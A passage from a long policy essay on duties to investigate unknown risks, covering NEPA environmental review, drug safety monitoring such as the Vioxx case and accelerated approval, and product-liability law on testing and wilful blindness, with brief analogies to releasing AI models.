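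Agencies can more easily justify skipping research as "unreasonable" than as "exorbitant", though CEQ had already made the same change to its own rule in 2020. Read literally, the new limit covers only screening and does not excuse an agency from research it needs for a full statement. But Venable's *NEPA Amendments* (2023) listed when agencies must do new research as one of the questions the amendments left open. Congress also set deadlines, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, of two years for a full statement and one year for an assessment. A study that needs three winters of deer counts will not fit within these deadlines unless someone starts it early.

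CEQ then withdrew its regulations, which rested on a 1977 order by President Carter. President Trump had revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and CEQ concluded that it might have no power to bind other agencies without it. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect on 11 April and covered all of the regulations, including the rule on missing information. CEQ received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 without changes, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026).

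Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Energy Department has made publishing a draft statement optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of Energy* (2025). That is a loss for an investigation, since a comment on the draft brought in the higher estimate for the Methow deer. The Interior Department rescinded over 80 per cent of its regulations, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), and moved most of its procedures into a handbook. Its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) still contain a useful rule that officials cannot use a categorical exclusion for an action with highly uncertain and potentially significant effects, or with unknown environmental risks.

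In May 2025 the Supreme Court made NEPA's requirements harder to enforce. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after producing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the statement inadequate because the board had not properly studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil at its destination. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* summarises the decision as holding that courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that the board did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway.

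Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a project can keep its approval even when a court finds its environmental impact statement defective. In his 2025 paper *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the law professor Robert Glicksman was struck by how suddenly sweeping deference to agencies had become a "bedrock principle", since the Court had told judges only a year earlier to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean.

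A limited duty to obtain missing data survives. An agency that does not know whether a project's effects are significant must at least write an assessment, unless an exclusion applies. A full statement must still cover the reasonably foreseeable effects and use reliable data. The agency must undertake new research when the choice among alternatives depends on it and the cost and time are reasonable, but the agency decides whether those conditions are met, and a court will rarely overrule it. No government-wide regulation now requires agencies to disclose what they could not find out, report opposing scientific views or evaluate an improbable catastrophe. Whether they do depends largely on their own procedures.

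### Europe and international law

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment dates from 1985. It covers private as well as public projects, and the developer, not the government, prepares the report. Some projects, such as oil refineries, nuclear power stations and motorways, always need an assessment. For a longer list of projects, national authorities decide whether one is needed, either case by case or by setting thresholds.

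The developer must supply the information that the authority reasonably needs, given current knowledge and methods, and must describe the main uncertainties and any difficulties in compiling the information. The authority can ask for more. European law therefore still requires disclosure of gaps, as CEQ's rule used to, but it has no comparable formula for deciding when someone must pay for new research. It also lets an authority approve a harmful project after considering the assessment. The stricter *Waddenzee* test applies only to protected nature sites.

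The International Court of Justice recognised a similar duty between countries in its 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment, after Argentina sued Uruguay over mills on the river that forms their border. The court held that general international law requires an assessment when a proposed industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. The assessment must come before the project starts, and monitoring must continue throughout its life. The court left each country to decide what its assessments should contain. It found that Uruguay had failed to notify the two countries' joint river commission properly, but it rejected Argentina's complaints about the assessment itself and let the one mill that had been built keep running.

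In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the court treated environmental assessment as part of the "stringent" care that countries must take to avoid significant harm to the climate. The opinion is not binding, and it too leaves the details of an assessment largely to national law. But its reasoning fits poorly with the *Seven County* decision two months earlier, because much of the climate damage from a railway that carries oil comes from burning the oil.

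### How well assessments work

Full statements are long and slow to prepare. CEQ found in 2020 that those finished between 2010 and 2018 had taken 4.5 years on average. A quarter took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than six. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, although CEQ's regulations had said since 1978 that the text should normally be under 150. The Methow Valley statement had almost 150 pages of text, plus 12 appendices. In 2023 Congress wrote the 150-page limit into the Act, with 300 pages allowed for unusually complex projects. Appendices don't count toward either limit, so agencies can move most of the material there.

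Estimates of how often opponents sue vary widely. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that lawsuits challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found suits against 28 per cent of the projects they studied, and against nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. Both can be right, because the first figure includes many routine exclusions and the second covers only big projects with full impact statements. The second figure is the relevant one for a company planning a large project.

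There is much less evidence on whether the predictions come true, because usually nobody goes back to check. Culhane, Friesema and Beecher (1987), in *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking*, compared 239 forecasts from 29 American impact statements with what happened. Fewer than 30 per cent were clearly close to the outcome, though few were plainly wrong, partly because so many were too vague to be disproved. Ralf Buckley (1991) checked the testable, quantified predictions he could find in Australia and put their average accuracy at 44 per cent. Some of the inaccuracy was unavoidable. *The Scientific Basis of NEPA* complained that ecologists had no equivalent of the government's soil maps to start from, and that the tedious work of compiling such data did little for a scientist's career.

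NEPA requires agencies to forecast environmental effects but does not generally require them to check those forecasts later. An agency that never learns how accurate its past forecasts were has little chance of improving them. The EU has required monitoring since a 2014 amendment, but only for projects approved despite significant adverse effects. The requirement therefore does not cover projects whose assessments wrongly predicted no such effects.

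Assessments seem to have a real but modest effect on decisions. Cashmore and colleagues (2004) reviewed the research in *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* and concluded that assessments play a limited part in decisions on design and consent. The Methow Valley decision fits that pattern, since the forester approved nearly the largest resort under consideration but ordered work on reducing the damage. The research may miss projects that developers quietly redesign or never propose because they expect an assessment, and nobody has a good count of those.

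Some assessments have little effect because they come too late. In the 1990s, American officials signed an agreement to support the Makah tribe's request to resume whaling, and assessed the environmental effects only afterwards. In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court ordered a new assessment because the officials had already promised their support and could hardly study the effects with an open mind.

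A developer can also split a project into pieces that each look too small to need a study. Ireland required assessments for work such as peat extraction only above certain size thresholds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland in 1999, partly because several smaller schemes could together do serious damage without any of them reaching the threshold. American courts also try to prevent splitting, but *Seven County* gives agencies more room to treat connected projects as separate.

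### The argument about delay

Critics of NEPA blame the courts more than the idea of assessment. Wedeking (2025) complains that judges could always find something missing: an effect described but not quantified, data that were too old, or one more alternative that the agency might have examined. He writes that even someone who read the whole Act would not know what a statement must contain. Congress required agencies to investigate without saying how much investigation was enough, so judges decided that case by case. The Supreme Court accepted much of this criticism in *Seven County*, where it said that fear of litigation had led agencies to take more time and write longer statements. Delay can also harm the environment, as when it holds up a solar farm that would have replaced a coal plant.

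NEPA's defenders reply that agencies usually win in court. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours reform, reviewed appeals court cases from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80 per cent of them. That record suggests that most assessments were adequate, but it helps builders little, because the cases took an average of 4.2 years to resolve after the agency had finished its review. Defenders also blame much of the delay on short-staffed agencies, uncertain funding and developers who change their plans. The range of completion times partly supports this explanation. A quarter of full statements took less than 2.2 years under the same Act and courts, so the legal duty alone cannot explain why others took more than six.

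## Investigating after release: the monitoring of medicines

Government agencies seldom check their forecasts about a dam or road after it is built. Drug regulators have to keep checking a medicine after approval, because the trials a company runs beforehand are too small and too short to reveal every serious side effect. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 4 per cent of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious harms those trials missed.

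### What trials before approval can miss

Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. The 3/*n* rule of thumb for AI test prompts, which statisticians call the rule of three, applies to patients too, so the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 1,000 of them could develop liver failure, even though there were no cases in the trials.

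The rule works for illnesses that almost nobody gets without the drug, because a single case stands out. An increase in heart attacks is much harder to detect. Suppose one patient in 1,000 would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug doubles that risk. It adds one case per 1,000 patients, the same as before, but the company would need about 23,500 patients on the drug and as many on a placebo to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

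Companies also tend to test drugs on healthier people than the eventual patients, and for months rather than years. A six-month trial would miss a harm that takes eight years to appear, as the lymphoma linked to breast implants typically did.

### How a signal is found and tested

Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects, called spontaneous reports because nobody collects them systematically. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, held more than nine million by 2010. No one can read that many, so analysts use software to look for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm and that merits checking.

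The simplest method is the proportional reporting ratio. Here is an invented example.

| Reports about | Liver failure | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 5 per cent of the reports about the new drug and 1 per cent of the reports about all other drugs, so the ratio is 5. By a common convention, analysts look further if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone then reads the individual reports to see, for example, how soon patients fell ill after starting the drug and whether they recovered after stopping it.

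A ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure five times as likely, because the table does not count the people who took the drug and omits most cases. Moslemzadeh and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported. The ratio also does not establish a cause, since doctors may be giving the drug to people whose livers were already failing.

A low ratio does not mean that a drug is safe either. Suppose another 1,600 patients report that the new drug makes them feel sick. Liver failure now accounts for 20 of 2,000 reports, or 1 per cent, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, even though the number of liver failure reports has not changed.

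All of this depends on somebody suspecting the drug in the first place. According to ACRP's *FDA Revises Clinical Trial Expectations for Approved Drugs* (2019), the FDA thinks spontaneous reports may be sufficient when a harm is rare, follows soon after the patient starts the drug, and has a low background rate. A heart attack in a 74-year-old who has taken a painkiller for a year fails on every count. (A developer that monitored a released AI model only through users' complaints would have the same blind spot.)

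Investigators can test a signal in medical records, which show prescriptions and hospital admissions whether or not anyone suspected a connection. The FDA set up Sentinel, a network of such databases, in 2008, and by 2016 it covered 178 million people. Investigators can use the records to calculate how often the suspected harm occurs among people who take a drug. But those people differ from people who don't take it, and statisticians can adjust only for the differences they know about. A randomised trial removes that problem because chance decides who gets the drug, but it is the slowest and most expensive option.

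### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. Its selling point was that it was easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. BTW Media reports that an FDA medical review had already discussed a biological reason why such drugs might promote blood clots and noted an imbalance in clot-related events. Merck's trials were too small to settle the matter and often left out the patients at highest risk.

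Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but 0.5 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*). Mukherjee (2001) also counted strokes and other clot-related events, and gave the relative risk as 2.38. The FDA received the results in June 2000.

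VIGOR had no placebo group, so either Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, somewhat as aspirin does. Merck preferred the second explanation. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 58 per cent of these events (1 − 1/2.38). *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, a later meta-analysis, pooled observational studies of naproxen and estimated its protective effect at about 14 per cent, or 25 per cent at the upper end of the confidence interval.

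The same meta-analysis added up the randomised trials of Vioxx year by year. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times as high as in the comparison groups (95 per cent confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). The meta-analysis concludes that Vioxx should have come off the market several years earlier.

This was less clear at the time. Another pooled analysis, of 23 trials and more than 28,000 patients, found no excess risk compared with a placebo. The relative risk was 0.84, but the confidence interval extended to 1.38, and patients had spent only about six months in the trials on average. Given these results, competent people could disagree in 2001 about whether Vioxx was dangerous, and that uncertainty was a good reason to investigate.

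*Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* recounts that the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems in February 2001 and that, although scientists urged it to ask for more safety trials, it asked Merck only to add precautions to the label. The new label came out in April 2002, nearly two years after the FDA had received the VIGOR results.

The answer came from a trial in which Merck tested whether Vioxx could prevent colon polyps, giving the drug to 1,287 people and a placebo to 1,299. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial* reports 46 clot-related events on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 against 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group took a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The complaint in *Failing the Public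 Health* (2004) is that the danger came to light "only by happenstance".

More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by then. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply that number by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in the polyp trial, and estimate 1.3 million additional heart attacks and strokes. This is probably far too high, because patients spent an average of 2.4 years in the trial, while many of the 80 million must have taken only a few packets. But even a tenth of that estimate, 130,000 heart attacks and strokes, would be a disaster.

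Spontaneous reports did not reveal the danger before Vioxx was withdrawn. Patadia and colleagues found that the first report in VigiBase blaming the drug for an acute heart attack arrived in late 2003. Their measure, a more cautious relative of the reporting ratio, did not cross their threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93 per cent had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only once the danger was public. The search terms listed in the paper do not include plain "myocardial infarction", so the search may have missed some earlier reports, but these are unlikely to have changed the findings much.

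Medical records might have given a warning sooner. Patadia and colleagues found that a strong association was detectable by the third quarter of 2000 in European databases covering 30 million people. They didn't adjust for patients' existing heart risks, and they admit that investigators at the time would have waited another six to twelve months for the data.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British doctors' records to study people who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They checked whether each patient was more likely to have been taking Vioxx in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. A clear association appeared within two years of the launch, with a ratio of 3.94. But prescriptions were still rising in those years, so any patient was more likely to be on Vioxx later than earlier, which would inflate the ratio. When they compared these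 patients with other Vioxx users, the association was much smaller, at 1.46, and took three years to emerge, which would still have been more than two years before the withdrawal. Both teams also had the advantage of knowing which drug and which harm to look for. Someone screening every drug for every harm in 2000 would have had to pick out Vioxx from many false alarms.

A duty to investigate probably arose before Merck began selling Vioxx, since a plausible mechanism and a small excess of clots would have met Judge Wald's "more-than-theoretical" standard. By June 2000 it is hard to see any argument against such a duty. Merck and the FDA had a randomised trial showing more than double the risk, and two explanations that called for opposite decisions. If naproxen was protective, Merck could keep selling Vioxx in good conscience, but if it wasn't, millions of people were taking a dangerous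 drug for joint pain. Merck and the FDA settled on a warning label, which told patients about the uncertainty but didn't help resolve it.

A dedicated trial would have been feasible, and it could have been less than half the size of VIGOR. At the rates in the polyp trial, following about 1,700 patients on Vioxx and 1,700 on a placebo for two years would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But with time to recruit them, Merck might not have had results before 2003. Combining the results of existing trials would have taken weeks, so a duty to investigate a drug ought to start with the data the company and the regulator already have.

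That holds only if the files are accurate. In *Expression of Concern*, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the published report of the VIGOR trial contained inaccurate data, which cast doubt on some of its conclusions. Merck had sponsored the trial, and company-funded research has its own biases.

### The power to require more research

The FDA had little power to order a safety trial of Vioxx. Before March 2008 it could require research after approval only in special cases, such as drugs for children or drugs approved on animal evidence alone. Otherwise it depended on what companies agreed to do. Congress changed this in 2007. FDA's *Procedures and Responsibilities for Developing Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* (2026), a manual for the agency's staff, gives three purposes for which it can now require a study or trial:

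1. to assess a known serious risk of the drug;
2. to assess signals of a serious risk;
3. to identify an unexpected serious risk, when available data indicate the potential for one.

VIGOR would have fitted the second. The third requires some data that already point towards harm, so it does not allow open-ended research. The FDA can impose a requirement when it approves the drug, or later if it learns of "new safety information".

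The agency also has to begin with the least burdensome method. It can require a study only after finding that reports of side effects and its own active surveillance of databases will not be enough. To require a clinical trial, in which investigators assign patients to treatments, it must also find that a study will not be enough.

This keeps companies from running expensive trials to learn what they could find in a database, and it spares patients needless experiments. The law doesn't require officials to watch each method fail before moving to the next, which could waste years. The FDA only has to find that the weaker method *will* not be sufficient. For heart attacks among elderly arthritis patients, it could have found this about spontaneous reports on the first day. It is less clear that it could have found the same about medical records, given what the European databases contained.

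The European Union requires the company to do more of the work at the start. It has used risk management plans since 2005, and a company must now submit one when it applies to sell a new medicine. The plan divides the important safety concerns into identified risks, potential risks and missing information, and sets out what the company will do to learn more about them. Routine monitoring is enough for some concerns, but for others the company commits to a particular study with a deadline. Nobody wrote such a plan for Vioxx in 1999, but it might have looked like this.

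| Category | What it covers | A possible entry for Vioxx | Research to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risk | Harms with good evidence of a link | Fluid retention | Measure how often it happens, and to whom |
| Potential risk | Harms with some reason for suspicion | Blood clots | Compare users with non-users, or run a trial |
| Missing information | Groups or uses nobody has studied enough | Patients with heart disease | Enrol such patients in a study |

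The last category is the most useful for drafting a duty to investigate, because the company has to write down what it doesn't know even where nobody has a reason to suspect harm. American agencies had to disclose gaps in their knowledge in environmental impact statements until the White House withdrew the rule. The EU also updates the plan as evidence comes in, so a potential risk can become an identified one or be removed from the list.

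A plan can't list harms that no one has thought of. To find those, regulators still rely on spontaneous reports and on people noticing odd patterns in records. The company also writes the first draft of the plan, and it has an interest in keeping the list of potential risks short.

### Whether companies finish the studies

Companies had 1,636 required studies open in the United States on 30 September 2024, according to the latest official figures, in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*. The agency counts 70 per cent of them as on schedule, but that includes 616 studies that had not begun and were not yet due to start. Of the 489 off schedule, 485 were late and four had ended early without a final report.

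Following the requirements from a single year is more informative. The FDA imposed 316 in fiscal year 2018, and their status at least six years later was as follows.

| Status in September 2024 | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 112 | 35% |
| Late | 75 | 24% |
| Released | 64 | 20% |
| Under way and on schedule | 33 | 10% |
| Final report submitted | 19 | 6% |
| Not yet begun, and not yet late | 13 | 4% |

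The FDA writes that most requirements from the earlier years were fulfilled, but its example is this 35 per cent, and the best year in its table, 2019, has only 40 per cent.

"Released" means that the FDA has dropped the study requirement because the study is no longer feasible or useful, or because the company has withdrawn the drug. Sometimes the agency replaces the requirement with a revised one. Cancelling a study of a drug that nobody takes any more is reasonable, but the people who did take it will never learn what the study would have found.

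Lateness isn't always the company's fault. Patients may be hard to recruit, and the FDA usually measures delay against the original timetable even if it has since agreed to a longer one. Studies in children are off schedule most often, at 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of the safety studies required under the 2007 law. Missing progress reports are harder to excuse. Companies were due to send the FDA 750 annual reports that year, and it never received 101 of them.

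Most old studies are eventually closed. FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* reports that companies had 1,636 unfinished studies when Congress passed the 2007 law, by coincidence the same number as in 2024, and that 98 per cent of the original group had been closed seventeen years later. In the part of the backlog that the FDA's drug centre handles, companies completed 1,119 studies and the agency released them from another 406, so more than a quarter of the closed studies ended without the company meeting its commitment.

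### Accelerated approval

Some drugs are approved before the study that should show whether they work is finished. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA introduced this form of conditional release because people with HIV were dying while they waited for trials to finish.

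Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* traces all 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024. Companies had confirmed the benefit in 189 cases and withdrawn the drug for that use in 45. The other 110 were still unconfirmed, most of them less than five years after approval. The group supports the pathway and regards this record as a success.

In the worst cases, confirmation is late or a drug stays on the market for years before it is withdrawn. In 2022 a government inspector found that 35 of 104 approvals still awaiting confirmation had missed their original deadline for it, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review from an institute that assesses the value of medicines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* finds that confirmation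 was overdue for 18 of 67 American cancer drugs. It also finds that 23 uses of cancer drugs that were approved on trials without a comparison group, and later withdrawn, had stayed on the market for five years on average, and one for ten.

Confirmation can also mean less than a patient would expect. Kaltenboeck and colleagues examined cancer drugs that were approved between 2013 and 2017 because they delayed tumour growth, and that later received full approval. They report that a third of these drugs were never shown to help patients live longer or better.

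Exondys 51, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, shows how loosely the conditions can be applied. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to restore it to at least 10 per cent of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. In trials, Exondys 51 achieved less than 1 per cent. The FDA approved it anyway in 2016. The manufacturer, Sarepta, missed its deadline for confirmatory evidence and still sells the drug.

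In December 2022 Congress tried to fix the delays. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) explains that the agency generally intends to do so. Under its guidance, the company must have started enrolling patients, be making progress and have a credible completion date. Companies must also report on these trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

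Confirmatory trials are harder to fill after accelerated approval because few patients will risk getting the placebo once they can simply have the drug. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures showing that cancer drugs took an average of three years to get full approval if the trial was already running at accelerated approval, and 4.9 years if it started afterwards. Part of that gap may exist because companies with promising drugs start trials sooner. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* finds that trials of drugs with larger benefits also finish sooner.

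Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Companies have fought the FDA over a withdrawal only three times. The two disputes before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one since took 7 months.

The FDA still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although the confirmatory trial did not have to start enrolling until early 2026. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so strictly requiring enrollment to begin before approval might have prevented both the approval and the trial.

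### For and against conditional release

The best argument for conditional release is that it has lengthened patients' lives. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what older Americans gained from cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 179,000 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, got a drug early, and together they gained about 76,000 years of life. The average gain was about five months, which is a lot in advanced cancer.

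Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gains in survival. Only 45 per cent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend survival, and 17 per cent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Naci and colleagues measured survival and spending, so their figures don't include the side effects that patients suffered from useless drugs.

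Defenders can fairly reply that nobody knew in advance which three approvals would matter so much, but people had some idea. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers, patient groups and elsewhere, who said that a drug was more likely to succeed if its effect on the surrogate endpoint was large than if it was small. A regulator could keep most of the benefit by reserving early release for drugs with large effects.

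Conditional release can also produce knowledge that a company would never get by waiting, since no trial before approval will include a million patients, but someone has to collect it. During a trial, a safety board watches the interim results and can stop the trial if too many people are being hurt. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that a patient who gets the same drug from her own doctor has no such protection.

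The company's incentives also change at release. Before approval, it can't earn anything until it finishes its trials. Afterwards, it is already earning, and the confirmatory trial brings only expense and the risk of losing the product if the result is bad. Requiring the trial to be under way helps, but a company can still be slow to finish it.

It is also hard to take a drug away from people who hope it will help them. Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Elevidys, received accelerated approval in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement and boys on a placebo by 1.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA gave the drug full approval for boys who could still walk, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. Then several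 patients died of liver failure. The FDA demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for boys who could walk.

In the calculation about when to release an AI model, early release was worthwhile if a year of use would reveal the defect and the developer could then easily withdraw the model. Vioxx's defect went undetected for five years because nobody was looking in the right place. Elevidys shows that withdrawal can be difficult even when everyone can see the problem.

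The law can make withdrawal easier by having approvals expire unless they are renewed. An American accelerated approval continues until the FDA acts to end it, so the company benefits from delay. The EU's equivalent, a conditional marketing authorisation, lasts one year. To keep selling the drug, the company has to apply for renewal and account for the required studies it has not completed.

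## What courts expect a maker to find out

A regulator can order a company to run a study before anyone gets hurt. Courts usually become involved afterwards, when they can decide that the company should have known about the danger and make it pay as if it had known.

An injured person usually sues for negligence. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have taken, and that this caused a foreseeable injury. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, whatever this one actually knew, so a company can be at fault for not knowing about a risk. Many countries also let her sue over a defective product without proving carelessness, under a rule called strict liability. But if she claims the company failed to warn her, courts usually still consider what it could have known.

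### The maker as expert

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969. At the end of the day he blew asbestos dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but the workers told one another that it dissolved when it reached the lungs. In 1969 his doctors diagnosed asbestosis, and the next year they found mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before his case came to trial.

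In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), six asbestos manufacturers argued on appeal to the Fifth Circuit that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968. Judge John Minor Wisdom rejected this argument. One expert had testified that dozens of articles about asbestos and health appeared before 1935. Wisdom held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so they must at least keep up with the science. They must also test their products, and the research has to be "commensurate with the dangers involved". A manufacturer can't rely on others to warn of a danger, and it bears the burden of showing that it did enough.

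None of the six manufacturers had ever tested how its products affected the workers who used them. In 1947 a body of industrial hygienists suggested a limit for asbestos dust in the air, but no manufacturer checked whether insulation workers were breathing more than that.

A quick study would not have been enough, because asbestosis usually takes at least ten to twenty years to show. Researchers who examined insulation workers in navy shipyards in 1945 found only three cases and called the work relatively safe. But 95 per cent of those workers had been in the trade for less than ten years. When Irving Selikoff and his colleagues examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union in the 1960s, they found signs of asbestosis in almost half, and lung abnormalities in over 90 per cent of those with more than forty years' experience.

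Wisdom held the manufacturers liable for failing to warn, not for breaching the duty to test, which he called "well-established". Their failure to test mattered because it helped to show what they should have known. Borel's lawyers also relied on other people's research, without which they could have proved that nobody tested the insulation but not what a test would have found.

### "Nobody could have known"

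A manufacturer can reply that the danger was undiscoverable when it sold the product, which lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), another asbestos case, the California Supreme Court treated evidence for this defence as relevant if liability for failing to warn depends on what the manufacturer could have known.

The state-of-the-art defence could mean that scientists had not published anything about the danger, or that no available test would have revealed it. Under the first reading, the maker of a new material could protect itself by not studying it. Wagner cites two California rulings that took the second reading. One treated long-term animal studies of a medical device as part of the state of the art, and the other included follow-up research on complaints about tampons and toxic shock syndrome. Under this reading, the defence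 does not help a company that did not do such research.

However, a company that investigated the risks can't rely on this defence. Some states don't recognise it, and claimants typically choose where to sue. Even in a state that recognises it, a jury may decide that a long and expensive testing programme fell slightly short.

### Wilful blindness

Many crimes require proof that the defendant knew something, so ignorance is a better defence in a criminal court than in a negligence case. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits that defence. The US Supreme Court stated the usual American test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents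 without telling him about the copying. The Court held that this counted as knowledge.

The court also held that carelessness, and even recklessness, would not be enough. The doctrine therefore does not apply to a company that never thinks of a harm, and it probably does not apply to one that thinks of the harm but neglects to test for it. It is more likely to apply to a company that cancels a study because it fears the result.

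### A statute that orders research

In Britain, a statute imposes a duty to do research. Section 6 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires anyone who designs or manufactures an article for use at work to carry out or arrange "any necessary research" to discover risks to health or safety and, as far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Manufacturers of substances used at work have the same duty.

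This duty to look for risks goes further than most duties in chemicals and drug law because it applies before anyone suspects a harm. The maker must remove risks only as far as is "reasonably practicable", but must do whatever research is "necessary" to find them. Section 6 also imposes a separate duty to test, which covers importers and suppliers as well as makers.

Parliament put some sensible limits on this duty. A company need not repeat research that someone else has done if it can reasonably rely on the results, and it is responsible only for matters within its control. Parliament also excluded risks that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. This exception is more awkward because the purpose of the research is to discover risks, so a prosecutor would have to show that the maker could have foreseen a danger it had not looked for.

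Breaching section 6 is a crime, but the Act does not let an injured worker sue over it, so the research duty depends on public enforcement. British inspectors have prosecuted companies under section 6 for supplying dangerous machinery. It is unclear whether a court has ever convicted a company solely for failing to do research. Prosecutors have little reason to bring that charge, because after an accident they can prove that a machine was unsafe more easily than that a particular study was necessary.

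### Why ignorance can still pay

In a civil case, the claimant has to prove causation. If she blames a chemical for her cancer, she must show that the chemical can cause that type of cancer and that it probably caused hers. Both steps require research that may not exist.

Good research may not be enough either. If the rates in the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx are right, the drug caused about 48 per cent of the clot-related events among its users (1 − 0.78/1.50, the rate on the placebo divided by the rate on the drug). On that figure alone, no patient could show that Vioxx had more likely than not caused her heart attack, even though it had caused nearly half of them. (Merck still agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims.)

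Wagner calls the result "immunity for ignorance". An invented example shows how strong the incentive not to test can be. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new product causes a slow disease, and that if it does, the victims' losses will total $1 billion. The company expects $200 million in profit. A reliable test costs $1 million, and any bad result will reach the victims' lawyers. If the company doesn't test, there is only a 5 per cent chance that someone else will produce the evidence the victims need.

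| What the company does | Expected cost to the company ($m) |
|---|---|
| Never tests | 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 |
| Tests, and drops the product if it is harmful | 1 + 0.1 × 200 = 21 |
| Tests, and sells it whatever the result | 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101 |

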